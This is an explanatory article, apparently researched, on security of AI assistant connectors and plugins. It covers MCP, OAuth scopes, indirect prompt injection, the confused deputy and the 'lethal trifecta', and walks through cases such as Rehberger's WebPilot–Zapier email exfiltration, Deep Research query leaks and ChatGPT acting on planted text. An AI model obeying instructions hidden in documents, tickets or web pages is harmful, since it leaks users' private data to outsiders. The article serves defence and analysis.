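# Connector and plugin security in AI assistants

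## What is a connector, and what happens when an assistant uses one?

A connector is an integration that lets an AI assistant read from or act in another service, such as a file store, a chat system or a mailbox. An assistant without connectors can draw on its model's training, the open web and whatever the user types or uploads. Once a user adds a connector, the assistant can also look up a colleague's message or put a meeting in a calendar. Each connector gives the model a set of tools, which are single operations such as "search files" or "send email". Anthropic (Claude) and Microsoft (Copilot) use the term "connector", while OpenAI now calls a connector an "app" in ChatGPT.

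OpenAI first connected ChatGPT to outside services in March 2023, through plugins. It shut them down on April 9, 2024 because few developers and users had adopted them, according to Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. Much the same design continued as "actions" inside custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular job, and OpenAI has set December 11, 2026 as the standard date for retiring those. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for communication between assistants and connectors. Linking M assistants to N services could take M × N separate integrations, but with a shared protocol each assistant and service has to implement it only once. By July 2026 developers were downloading the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).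 Directories built on the standard followed. OpenAI opened one for ChatGPT in December 2025 and renamed its connectors "apps", according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT App Directory and Opens Apps SDK in Preview*. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced it with a Plugin Directory. Unlike the 2023 plugins, which were single connectors, a plugin in this directory is a bundle of apps and written instructions for some task, and a few of these bundles connect to nothing, as OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains.

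### One request from start to finish

OpenAI suggests "Find my project brief in Google Drive and summarize the next steps" as a first prompt to try with a connected account. OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* describes how to link the account first. The user selects Google Drive in ChatGPT's settings, signs in to Google, and reviews and approves the permissions Google lists. Google then issues an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. The assistant's side stores the token and sends it with later requests.

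A token carries scopes, which are named permissions. For SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, OpenAI lists several that ChatGPT may request. Files.Read.All lets ChatGPT read files that the signed-in user can access, and Files.ReadWrite.All lets it change them as well. The offline_access scope keeps the connection active so the user doesn't have to sign in for every request. "All" means that the permission the assistant uses to fetch one project brief also lets it fetch every other file the user can open.

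Most of the controls a user sees afterwards do not change the token. In Claude, a user can switch a connector off for one conversation, but Anthropic notes that Claude stays signed in to the service until the user disconnects it. ChatGPT's permission settings likewise control only whether ChatGPT asks before using access it already has. Administrators of company accounts can also disable individual actions for some apps. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* treats the service's approval, the OAuth scopes and these action settings as separate checks. An action can stay disabled after its scope is approved, and disabling it does not withdraw the scope.

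Once the account is linked, the assistant's software (the client, in MCP's vocabulary) requests a list of available tools from the connector's side (the MCP server). The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to list only the tools that the user's granted scopes permit. The client then places the descriptions in the model's context, the text it uses to produce a reply.

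Such a description contains little, as an early example from the travel site Kayak shows. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023), which examined 268 ChatGPT plugins from June 2023, includes a simplified version of the manifest, or descriptive file, that Kayak supplied for its plugin.

| Entry in the manifest | What Kayak put there | What the entry is for |
|---|---|---|
| name_for_model, name_for_human | KAYAK, in both | Identifies the plugin to the model and to the user |
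| description_for_model | An offer to search flights, stays and rental cars, or to suggest destinations within a budget | Enters the context, where the model compares it with the user's request |
| description_for_human | The same sentence | Tells the user what the plugin does |
| auth | A sign-in type | Sets how the plugin authenticates requests |
| api | A link to a second file | Leads to the specification of the plugin's operations |
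| contact_email, legal_info_url | Contact and legal details | Lets people reach the developer and read the terms |

The second file defined the operations, including searchFlights, which had a one-line summary about finding flights on a route for certain dates. One of its arguments was "origin", a text value, with a note that Kayak would approximate the starting point if the request left it out.

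Almost everything that steers the model here is prose written by the connector's developer. The model decides whether a request calls for Kayak by comparing the request with the description Kayak wrote. The format also has separate fields for the text shown to the user and the text sent to the model. Kayak put the same sentence in both, but a developer could make them different. A tool definition in MCP also has a name, description and argument schema, and it may add a display title, an output schema and "annotations" about how the tool behaves. Clients must treat those annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

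When the user sends the request about the project brief, the model picks a tool whose description fits and writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and supplies its arguments. In the sample call published with the July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol, the tool is "search" and the argument is "otters". For the Drive request, the model might name a file-search tool and supply "project brief". The model only writes the call and never contacts Google itself. The client decides whether to send the call.

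An approval prompt fits in that gap. Claude can pause and offer "Allow once" or "Always allow". ChatGPT's settings range from asking before every read to, for some eligible apps, allowing every supported action without a further prompt. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that clients show users the arguments before sending them, to prevent exfiltration (the movement of private data to a place where an outsider can read it). Because these are recommendations, a client can omit them and still conform to the standard.

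Once the client sends the call, the server checks the caller's authority, runs the operation in the underlying service and returns a result. The July 2026 revision of MCP tightened the authorisation rules and removed sessions, so each request must now include everything the server needs to process it. If a task needs several linked calls, such as filling a shopping basket, the server can return an identifier for the basket, which the model includes in each later call. The specification advises developers to check the caller's authorisation again on every such call, because the identifier itself doesn't grant access.

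An assistant can send out other information along with the arguments. Iqbal and colleagues found in OpenAI's documentation that in 2023 ChatGPT could add a user's country and state to a plugin request even when the user had mentioned neither. Apps today may receive more. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks the design service Canva for a business flyer, and Canva may use ChatGPT's stored memory that it is a dog-walking business. The app may also see the user's IP address, device type and approximate location, as a website would.

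The result, which may contain text, images, audio, links or whole documents, then goes into the model's context. If the first search returns only file names, the model can make another call to open the right file. If a call fails, the client should pass the error message to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again. A single sentence from the user can therefore lead to several calls. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a file update in which the agent calls one tool to read the file, generates the new content and calls a second tool to write it back.

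The assistant can also use what it retrieved from Drive in later steps. ChatGPT can use information from an app when it words a web search, and if the user has memory switched on, it may remember some of that information, unless the app or source restricts this. A cycle can also begin without a person typing. Eligible ChatGPT users can set up tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message, a new message in a Slack channel or activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed code change) arrives. Someone outside the company can therefore start the assistant working by sending an email, although the task pauses if it reaches an action that needs the user's approval.

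### Where the data and the code sit

The Drive request used a live connector, which fetches data from the service at the time of the request. A synced connector copies the data in advance. Microsoft 365 Copilot supports both, and Microsoft's *Connectors overview* explains the difference. An administrator sets up a synced connector for the whole organisation. It crawls the outside source and stores each item in Microsoft's own index with an access control list, which records who may see the item. Copilot then shows users only the items they could open at the source. Microsoft's live connectors, which it calls federated, leave the data where it is and fetch it through MCP after each user has signed in. They can search and read data but cannot write anything back.

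Copying data makes search fast and broad, but it also creates a second store that somebody has to protect. The copy can be out of date, because a synced connector checks the source only periodically. OpenAI has moved from syncing toward live access. Its administrator guidance states that administrator-managed sync is no longer available in ChatGPT and that members connect Google Drive for live access, although its general help page on apps still mentions syncing for some apps.

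A remote MCP server runs on the service's infrastructure, and the assistant reaches it over the web. A local one typically runs on the user's computer and exchanges text with the assistant through the operating system's standard input and output streams, as Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* describes. Anthropic recommends local servers for tools that need access to something on the computer, such as its files, its clipboard or a database stored only there. Scopes and the service's own access rules limit what a remote Drive connector can reach in Drive. A local server may run with the user's own rights on the machine, as Li and colleagues point out. In that case, OAuth scopes don't limit its access to the user's files, though a sandbox, a confined space in which the program runs, can.

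Connectors also differ in who wrote them. Microsoft builds and maintains some itself, including some for other companies' platforms, and its partners supply more. The directory for Claude includes servers from Anthropic and from outside developers, under the labels "Verified" and "Community". A connector built by the assistant's maker involves no new company beyond the service that already holds the data. A third-party connector may add another company, which receives the arguments of every call and handles them under its own terms. OpenAI reviews its "Verified" plugins for quality, reliability and usefulness, but warns that the badge does not replace an organisation's own security review. OpenAI does not verify custom apps that a workspace adds.

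### Instructions hidden in data

Most software keeps commands and data apart. For example, a program can send a database a query with a blank in it and send the customer's name separately, so the database treats the name as a name whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation, and receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of the project brief as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part came from, and developers train models to give a user's words more weight than a document's, but this is a learned tendency that nothing inside the model enforces as a rule. Having the model ignore every instruction in a file wouldn't help, because people often want an assistant to work through a checklist or reply to an email that asks for something.

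Li and colleagues say that MCP partly separates data from instructions, because the model has to act through typed operations with defined arguments. This is true of what the model sends. For example, a search tool with one text argument can only search. The separation is much weaker for what the model receives, because tool descriptions arrive as free prose and results very often do too.

An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in content the assistant reads so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. Suppose the user shares the folder containing the project brief with a contractor, who adds a paragraph to the brief telling any assistant that opens it to find the user's latest salary letter and email it to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary, the model reads that paragraph, and its next tool call may be a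 search for the letter, even though the contractor never interacted with the assistant. Kim and colleagues class this attacker as highly realistic but the most constrained of those they consider, able only to alter material that the assistant may later retrieve. They treat malicious instructions in a tool's own name or description as a separate attack, tool poisoning.

Security engineers have long called a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy. The program has legitimate authority, and someone without that authority tricks the program into using it. An office print service, for example, might be able to read every file on the company's server because it has to print whatever staff send it. An employee who may not open the payroll file asks the service to print it. The service checks its own permissions instead of the employee's and prints the file. In the Drive example, the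 contractor has no access to the salary letter, but the assistant holds a token that grants access.

This is why ordinary access control fails to catch the problem. MCP servers must implement access controls, and in the contractor's case those controls would work as designed, because the token is genuine, it belongs to the user, and the call falls within the token's scopes. But they cannot establish whether the user or a paragraph in a shared file prompted the call. Injection and the confused deputy can also occur separately. A hidden instruction that only makes a summary misleading is injection without a confused deputy, because it doesn't use anyone's authority. If a server holds one broad credential and doesn't check who is calling, it is a confused deputy even without injection.

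Two established ideas in computer security address this kind of damage. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. A token limited to the project folder would have kept the salary letter out of reach. Data-loss prevention (DLP) refers to controls that recognise sensitive data and block, redact or log its movement. These controls could have detected the letter as it was being sent out.

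## Why does each added connector widen exposure?

The contractor in the Drive example can obtain the salary letter only if the assistant reads text that the contractor wrote, can open the letter, and can send it out. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The trifecta is private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel, all available to the same assistant. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could get into the model's input. An outbound channel is any assistant action that an outsider can observe, such as a web request, a loaded image or a sent message.

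Willison points out that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources. A user can judge each connector sensibly on its own and still end up with all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out.

### Taking away one part

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, that opens a spam message with a hidden instruction to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The attack requires the full trifecta of untrusted input, private data and a way to send that data out. If Email-Bot reads only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends, the instruction never reaches the model. If it runs in a test environment without the user's real mail, it may obey the instruction but has no private mail to forward. If it can write only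 to trusted recipients, or if a person has to check each draft, it may gather the mail but can't send it to the attacker.

None of this depends on the model recognising a hidden instruction, which Meta thinks no model can yet do reliably. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session, and should be supervised if it needs all three. An assistant can still browse the web and then open internal systems in the same session, provided it loses the ability to communicate before opening them and doesn't regain it.

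Removing the outbound channel protects mainly against leaks. The assistant can still follow a hidden instruction to write a distorted summary or delete files. Meta's version of the third property therefore covers making any change as well as communicating.

### Counting the routes

Two connectors that look safe separately can complete the trifecta together. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* gives a hypothetical example that combines Confluence, which holds a company's internal knowledge base, with Zendesk, where the company answers support tickets. (PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors.) The Confluence connector can only read, and customers can't write in the knowledge base. The Zendesk connector gives no access to internal articles. A customer files a ticket that contains a hidden instruction. When an employee asks the assistant to deal with the ticket,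 the model follows the instruction by opening a sensitive Confluence article and posting its text as a reply, which the customer reads. Confluence supplies the private data, and Zendesk supplies both the untrusted text and the channel for sending the data out.

A route needs one private source, one untrusted source and one outbound channel, so the number of possible routes is the product of the three counts.

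| What the assistant has | Private sources | Untrusted sources | Outbound channels | Possible routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file store, read-only | 1 (the files) | 1 (files that outsiders share) | 0 | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| The same, plus web fetching | 1 | 2 (adds web pages) | 1 (web requests) | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| The same, plus email | 2 (adds the mailbox) | 3 (adds incoming mail) | 2 (adds sent mail) | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |

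Email adds one to every column, which is why the total rises from 2 to 12. The effect of a new connector depends on what the assistant already has. A new private source adds a number of routes equal to the number of untrusted sources times the number of outbound channels. A read-only payroll connector would therefore add 2 routes to an assistant with files and web fetching (2 × 1), but 6 to one that also has email (3 × 2). An administrator who reviewed only the payroll connector would see no difference between the two cases.

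The number of possible routes shows only how many combinations a defender has to think about. Some routes may be very hard to use, so an assistant with twelve isn't six times as likely to leak as one with two.

Most of the danger seems to come from combining tools. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers that users can download and run. They ran the suspicious ones in a real client and confirmed that 1,062 could play some part in a leak. Of these, 472 could only take in outside text, 391 could only reach private data, and 180 could only send data out. Just 2 could do all three. A web-fetching tool can't read private files, but a hidden instruction on a page it fetches can lead the model to call a file-reading tool next.

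How often an attack along such a route succeeds varies a great deal between models. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026), who work for the connector maker StackOne, tested such attacks in simulated services. In 50 scenarios they hid text in one connector to steer a write through another, and the attack succeeded 68% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added filter. In a larger set of 215 scenarios, success ranged from 32% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. The figures for the larger set are upper bounds, because the researchers kept only scenarios that had already worked, at least partly, on Haiku.

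Newer models have done much better in at least one setting. In a test Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent, Claude Code, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of the company's 2026 models. The agent ran in a mode that blocks some actions automatically. In August 2026, Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the result and doubted that the mode could catch a malicious software package that looked like a normal part of the job.

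In *Quantifying MCP Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Yosef, a co-founder of the security company Pynt, reports a "high-risk" share of 9% with one MCP server, 52% with three and 92% with ten. The study recorded whether each server handled untrusted input and whether it exposed a sensitive capability. Its percentages are therefore better evidence of how often those two conditions occur together than of how often attacks happen.

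### What each type of connector adds

PromptArmor audited common connectors, checking what sensitive data and untrusted text each one brings in and what actions it allows. The table draws on that audit but includes only the actions that an outsider might observe.

| Connector | Private data | Untrusted text | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Contracts, credentials, legal correspondence | Messages and attachments from any sender | Sending and forwarding |
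| Calendar | Attendees, agendas, locations | Invitations from any outside party | Inviting outsiders, or editing an event they can see |
| Files | Financial models, customer data, board papers | Files and comments from outside collaborators | Sharing links, or edits to a file that outsiders can open |
| Chat | Internal channels, direct messages | Channels shared with other organisations, posts by third-party apps | Posts in a shared channel |
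| Tickets | Security tickets, roadmaps, customer escalations | Tickets and comments from customers | Replies and comments that customers can read |
| Code | Proprietary source code, passwords left in code | Issues, proposed changes and README files from outside contributors | Issues, comments and code in a public repository |
| Customer records | Contact details, contract terms, deal values | Web forms, emails and survey answers from customers | Usually none, unless a portal or automatic email shows the record to the customer |

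With both reading and writing switched on, every connector type except customer records can normally supply the whole trifecta by itself. A mail connector alone gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 route. GitHub's official connector also supplied all three parts when Willison wrote about it in May 2025, because it could read issues filed by strangers, reach private repositories and open pull requests.

A connector's place in the table depends on which of its tools are available. OpenAI's Gmail connector for developers, now a legacy product, can search and read mail but not send it. It brings in private data and untrusted text, but data can leave only by another route. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) separates trusted from untrusted data within a single mail connector. It trusts contacts and drafts, because the mail program manages them itself, but not received messages and attachments. Drafts can still contain untrusted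 text, since a reply often quotes the message it answers.

A connector can also add attack routes even when its subject is harmless. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) pairs a malicious weather server with a banking server. The weather server can't query the banking server directly, but it can supply text that instructs the assistant to do so. Its operator also receives the arguments of every call made to it, and OpenAI warns developers that a malicious server can take anything that enters the model's context. A connector from an unknown developer therefore counts as both an untrusted source and an outbound channel.

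### Reading can also leak

Making a connector read-only sometimes, but not always, prevents it from sending data out. Supabase, a database service, recommends a read-only setting for its connector. Willison notes that this setting stops an attack in which the assistant would copy private records into a support ticket that the attacker can read.

To search, the assistant has to send the query to whoever runs the search service. If the model follows a hidden instruction to put the contents of a private document in the query, it sends those contents to the service. PromptArmor explains that an attacker who controls the service can read them in its logs, even if the search returns nothing useful.

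Fetching a web page can expose data in much the same way. An attacker can get the model to request a URL on the attacker's site with a document title or an email address added to the end, and the site logs the full URL. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that this can happen in the background, for instance when the assistant loads an image, so the user may never notice.

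In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that search queries could leak data from one connector to another in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a mode that investigates a question for many minutes without supervision. According to Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, OpenAI accepted a custom connector for this mode only if it had exactly two tools, "search" and "fetch". Rehberger built a compliant connector that logged every query, connected it and Linear, a ticket system, to ChatGPT, and asked for a table of open issues. To encourage a leak, he planted instructions in Linear tickets and in the custom connector's tool description. ChatGPT sent sensitive information from the tickets to the custom connector. One query combined details of a live service with its credentials, which ChatGPT had gathered from several tickets.

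One ticket also contained an old injection test that Rehberger had written for a different product. ChatGPT read it and seemed to start looking for a Slack tool so it could post a message. OpenAI has since extended its check for data passing to third parties to cover Deep Research's searches.

Outbound channels are therefore easy to undercount. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed two weeks of Rehberger's reports on various assistants and coding agents. Data could leave through images, web requests and the lookups that find a site's network address. The route count treats web fetching as one outbound channel, which may understate the product's exposure.

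### Browsing, uploads and memory

The count should include whatever the assistant could do before the user connected anything. Built-in web browsing brings in untrusted text and provides an outbound channel. An uploaded file may be private, untrusted or both. Memory is a private source because it carries details from earlier conversations into later ones. Adding memory to the assistant with files and web fetching raises the number of possible routes from 2 to 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. Adding email as well raises it to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

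Even without connectors, some assistants have all three parts of the trifecta, which are a private source, an untrusted source and an outbound channel. In July 2026 Willison described a demonstration in which Ayush Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude using only its memory and web-fetching tool. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. A company that approves its first connector for a product like this may already have all three parts in place.

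### Does the assistant see only what the user could already see?

A connector gives an assistant almost no access beyond what its user already has. In May 2026, Microsoft tested its own Copilot and the enterprise versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on SharePoint files. None of the four could open a file that the user had no access to. Microsoft published the tests to argue that Copilot is safer than its rivals, so its finding that the rivals also respected these limits is fairly believable.

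The tests also showed some exceptions. When ChatGPT and Gemini use synced copies, they apply the permissions recorded at the last sync, so someone who has just lost access to a file may still be able to see its contents. On a site restricted to certain groups, Claude told a user outside those groups that a file existed and summarised it from information in the search results.

An employee may have permission to open thousands of files but only ever look at a few dozen. An assistant with the same access can search all of them in seconds and put details from several into one answer, as ChatGPT did with Rehberger's tickets.

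An agent may read far more than the task needs. *GapLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent working on a website reaches a required field that the user's materials don't cover. The agent searches other sources it can reach, and everything it opens stays in its context. The website's guidance then leads it to submit more of this material than the task requires. A person might search just as widely for a missing reference number but would be unlikely to paste in everything they had read.

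The assistant may also follow instructions in an outsider's text, whereas most employees wouldn't email a salary letter to a stranger just because a paragraph in a project brief told them to. Precise requests help a little. In Dingeto and Leeney's tests, two kinds of attack succeeded at most 2% of the time because the user had set an explicit limit, such as updating only the description.

### Oversharing

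The argument about access also assumes that existing permissions are correct, and in many organisations they aren't. Oversharing means files were open to too many people before any assistant searched them. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives the example of a SharePoint site with sensitive personnel documents that someone had shared with "Everyone except external users". The mistake could go unnoticed while people had to navigate to the site by hand. Copilot can bring up those documents as soon as an employee asks a matching question, without giving anyone new access and without any attacker or hidden instruction.

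The causes are mostly mundane. Microsoft lists sites open to the whole organisation, sharing links that default to "everyone", and folders whose permissions no longer match the surrounding site's. Microsoft also notes in its SharePoint guidance that users save important files without checking who else can open the location, which may include people outside the company.

Oversharing increases how much data a single route can expose. An attacker who takes over one ordinary account, or plants an instruction that one ordinary user's assistant reads, may be able to reach every document open to the whole company. The number of routes stays the same, because a file store counts as one private source however many files it exposes.

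Microsoft recommends first scanning for files that too many people can open. Site owners then tighten permissions, remove old access and apply sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", that other software can enforce. Some people will lose access they relied on. Microsoft also advises repeating the process, because the problem returns as staff create files, join groups and send each other sharing links.

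## What went wrong with the first ChatGPT plugins?

OpenAI knew about the main danger before it released the first plugin. Its March 23, 2023 announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, reported that testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent email and misuse the information they received. OpenAI therefore let people in gradually from a waiting list. It also limited its own browsing plugin to fetching pages, so the plugin couldn't submit forms, and admitted that this reduced some risks without eliminating them.

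The first twelve outside plugins included ones from Expedia, Slack and Zapier, a service that connects applications. OpenAI opened the plugin store to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers in May 2023, according to *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2024).

### From a web page to a mailbox

Johann Rehberger first noticed the problem when he had ChatGPT open a web page and text on the page made it call Expedia's plugin for a harmless flight search without asking him. In *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, he describes then looking for a plugin that could act with the user's authority and finding Zapier's. Once the user had approved access, ChatGPT could use it to read their mail, Google Drive and Slack.

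His demonstration in May 2023 combined Zapier with WebPilot, a plugin that fetched web pages. It went as follows:

1. The attacker places instructions on a web page. Anyone who can add text to a page can do this, not only its owner.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to open the page, and WebPilot returns the text with the instructions in it.
3. The model follows them and calls Zapier to fetch the user's latest email, which it summarises in 20 words.
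4. The model adds the summary to the end of a URL on the attacker's site.
5. The model has WebPilot fetch that URL, and the attacker's server receives the summary.

Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* describes an attack in which the user had asked only to see a web page. He called it the first working proof of concept he had seen of a prompt injection that extracted private data through ChatGPT plugins.

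Rehberger named the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, an older attack on web browsers. In the browser version, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a command to a device the visitor controls, such as a home router, which may then change its firewall settings. The browser is the confused deputy, as ChatGPT was in Rehberger's demonstration. The plugin version is worse in one respect, because ChatGPT can read the reply to a forged request and send it to the attacker, who usually can't see the reply in the browser version. Plugins that can only read data are therefore also at risk.

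Zapier quickly added a confirmation step outside the chat that required the user to be signed in. A confirmation inside the chat would have done little good, because the attacker's text was already directing ChatGPT there. Rehberger pointed out that an attacker could tell ChatGPT to click a confirmation link. Opening the link isn't enough to pass the authenticated step, because Zapier also needs proof that the account holder is approving.

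This protected Zapier's users, but every other developer still had to build something similar. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to stop plugins from triggering each other by default, and to show users which plugin was about to run and what data it would receive. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reported that hidden instructions in PDFs, as well as web pages, could trigger other plugins.

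### Chat with Code

OpenAI then published a rule that it would reject any plugin that took actions without asking the user to confirm them. Rehberger checked whether OpenAI was enforcing it. In Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth. He concentrated on those 51 because they probably acted in the user's name and might have had access to personal data. He tested only a few, so his count doesn't show how many were vulnerable.

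Chat with Code, which worked with a user's GitHub account, was one plugin that failed. In Rehberger's demonstration, a malicious web page could make the plugin steal private code or switch all of the user's private repositories to public. Making the repositories public exposes the code on GitHub itself, so the attacker doesn't need a web request to extract it.

Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times, with little response, and some plugin developers never answered his emails. OpenAI acted after a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue by itself during a conversation. Chat with Code and a link-reading plugin had both been switched on. The story reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, and a few hours later OpenAI removed Chat with Code for failing to ask for confirmation, according to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with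 Code" Plugin From Store*. There was no sign of an attacker in the Reddit case, and Rehberger's exploits were demonstrations.

### What 268 plugins could do

Iqbal and colleagues examined the whole store while Rehberger was testing individual plugins. They started with attacks that earlier researchers had found on the web, on phones and in connected household devices, and kept those that a plugin, a user or the ChatGPT platform could carry out. They then looked for new attacks by asking how each party could abuse its abilities. They grouped the attacks by attacker and target, and then by the attacker's goal.

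They tested this taxonomy on the 268 plugins in the store on June 6, 2023, and a few later ones. They read each plugin's manifest and list of operations, and installed those that looked capable of an attack. Whenever they found an attack they had missed, or one that couldn't work, they revised the taxonomy. The table gives seven of its classes.

| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins with the capability | Example |
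|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's machine | 2 | ChatSSHPlug asked users for a server password or private key |
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's account on another service | 27 | Upskillr appeared twice in the store, with the same code but different developers |
| Plugin and user | Collect the user's data | 35 | PDF Exporter received the conversation, including credentials in it |
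| Plugin and platform | Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 | AMZPRO made ChatGPT reply only in English, even when nobody was using the plugin |
| Plugin and platform | Divert requests meant for a plugin | 1 | ChatGPT apparently invented shoe listings for Tira, a beauty shop |
| Plugin and plugin | Take another plugin's requests | 12 | Lexi Shopper received Amazon requests even when the user had ruled out third-party services |
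| Plugin and plugin | Take every request on a topic | 14 | Expedia's description told ChatGPT to use its plugin for all travel questions |

The largest group, with 37 plugins, could manipulate users, for example by showing only the flights that earned the plugin's owner the most.

The researchers caution that none of this proves malice. They counted what plugins could do, and a risky ability may come from a bug, a poorly defined interface or ChatGPT's lack of a safer way to do the job. PDF Exporter, for instance, has to receive a conversation to turn it into a PDF. The second Upskillr may have been an imitation, but its server never responded, so the researchers couldn't tell what it was for.

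The AMZPRO plugin helped people write product descriptions for Amazon, and its own description contained an instruction to use English. This instruction affected conversations unrelated to Amazon because all enabled plugins shared one context. The shared context also let one plugin see what the user had discussed with another. Iqbal and colleagues recommended running each plugin separately and passing data between them only through a defined channel.

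The researchers sent their findings to OpenAI, which thanked them but replied that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. They answered that users and plugins were at risk as well. At least one plugin developer also reported its problem to OpenAI because only OpenAI could fix it, but OpenAI did not fix it.

### Flaws in account linking

In June 2023 Salt Labs, the research team of the API security company Salt Security, found a flaw in the way ChatGPT installed plugins. *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) describes this flaw and two others, which Salt published in March 2024 after the affected companies had fixed them.

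To link an account, ChatGPT sent the user to the plugin's website to approve the connection. The website then sent the user back to ChatGPT through a link containing a secret code, which ChatGPT used to connect to the account. Each flaw affected a different part of this exchange.

The first flaw was in ChatGPT itself, which didn't properly check that the person finishing a plugin installation was the person who had started it. An attacker could begin installing a malicious plugin, stop before the last step and send the final link to someone else. If that person clicked it, ChatGPT installed the plugin in their account without asking, and could forward their later messages to the attacker. Sites usually prevent this by creating a random "state" value at the start and checking for it at the end. ChatGPT's state value wasn't random, so an attacker could guess it.

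The second flaw was in PluginLab, a framework that developers had used to build dozens of plugins. Its server didn't check who sent a request, so it returned a member's secret code to anyone who supplied that member's ID. Anyone could work out the ID from the member's email address. One affected plugin was AskTheCode, which answers questions about a user's GitHub repositories. An attacker who knew a user's email address could have used the plugin to read that user's private repositories without the user clicking on anything.

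The third flaw appeared in several plugins, including Charts by Kesem AI. These plugins didn't check the address they sent the code to, so an attacker could give someone a login link that sent the code to the attacker's own site. Some other plugins checked only that the address was on ChatGPT's domain. That wasn't enough, because every plugin had its own return address on that domain, and an attacker could substitute a malicious plugin's address.

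These were ordinary web flaws that any website that links accounts could have had, and none of the attacks depended on misleading the model. TechTarget notes that redirect manipulation, the third flaw, existed long before ChatGPT. The remedies are also well known. Developers can use a random state value, check who is asking for a code, and accept only exact return addresses. They can fix such flaws completely. Zapier's confirmation step, by contrast, let a person block a harmful action but didn't stop the model from following the web page's instructions.

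Salt Security (2024) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. PluginLab investigated its own systems and reported that no user data had been compromised.

Yan and colleagues found more conventional access problems when they examined 1,038 plugins in the store's final months. The servers behind 173 of them answered requests from outside ChatGPT. This was not always a serious fault, since 141 of these plugins had declared no authentication, and a weather plugin, for example, can reasonably answer anyone. The other 32 were supposed to require authentication. Eight of those returned data when the researchers added a token from the plugin's public manifest. OpenAI's security team acknowledged the findings but called them outside its scope. Five of the eight tokens still worked on the store's last day.

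### The shutdown and the actions that followed

OpenAI ended plugins in stages. In November 2023 it introduced custom GPTs, stopped accepting new plugins and took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen. From March 19, 2024, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them, and existing plugin conversations ended on April 9, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum.

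Security doesn't seem to have been the reason the first ChatGPT plugins failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that plugins lacked "product market fit", Gizmodo reported. Li and colleagues add that building a plugin required programming skill and that the format couldn't describe complicated, multi-step procedures.

Carmel considered custom GPTs, whose actions replaced plugins, a major security improvement, partly because ChatGPT now warned users before it sent data to a third party. The warnings didn't limit what data an action could request, however. For *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) collected 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 actions in May 2024. They used a language model to classify the data described in the actions' written specifications and found 145 types. A fifth of the actions requested ten or more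 items. They also report that 9.1% of GPTs contained actions that collected passwords, access tokens or other credentials, which OpenAI prohibited.

Wu and colleagues then compared these requests with the actions' privacy policies. Only 5.8% of actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected, although nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) made a similar comparison for sensitive data and found that 29.27% of actions, mostly lesser-known ones, collected too much. Both studies relied on what developers had written, so they show what data the actions requested but not what happened to it afterwards.

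### What the plugin design did better

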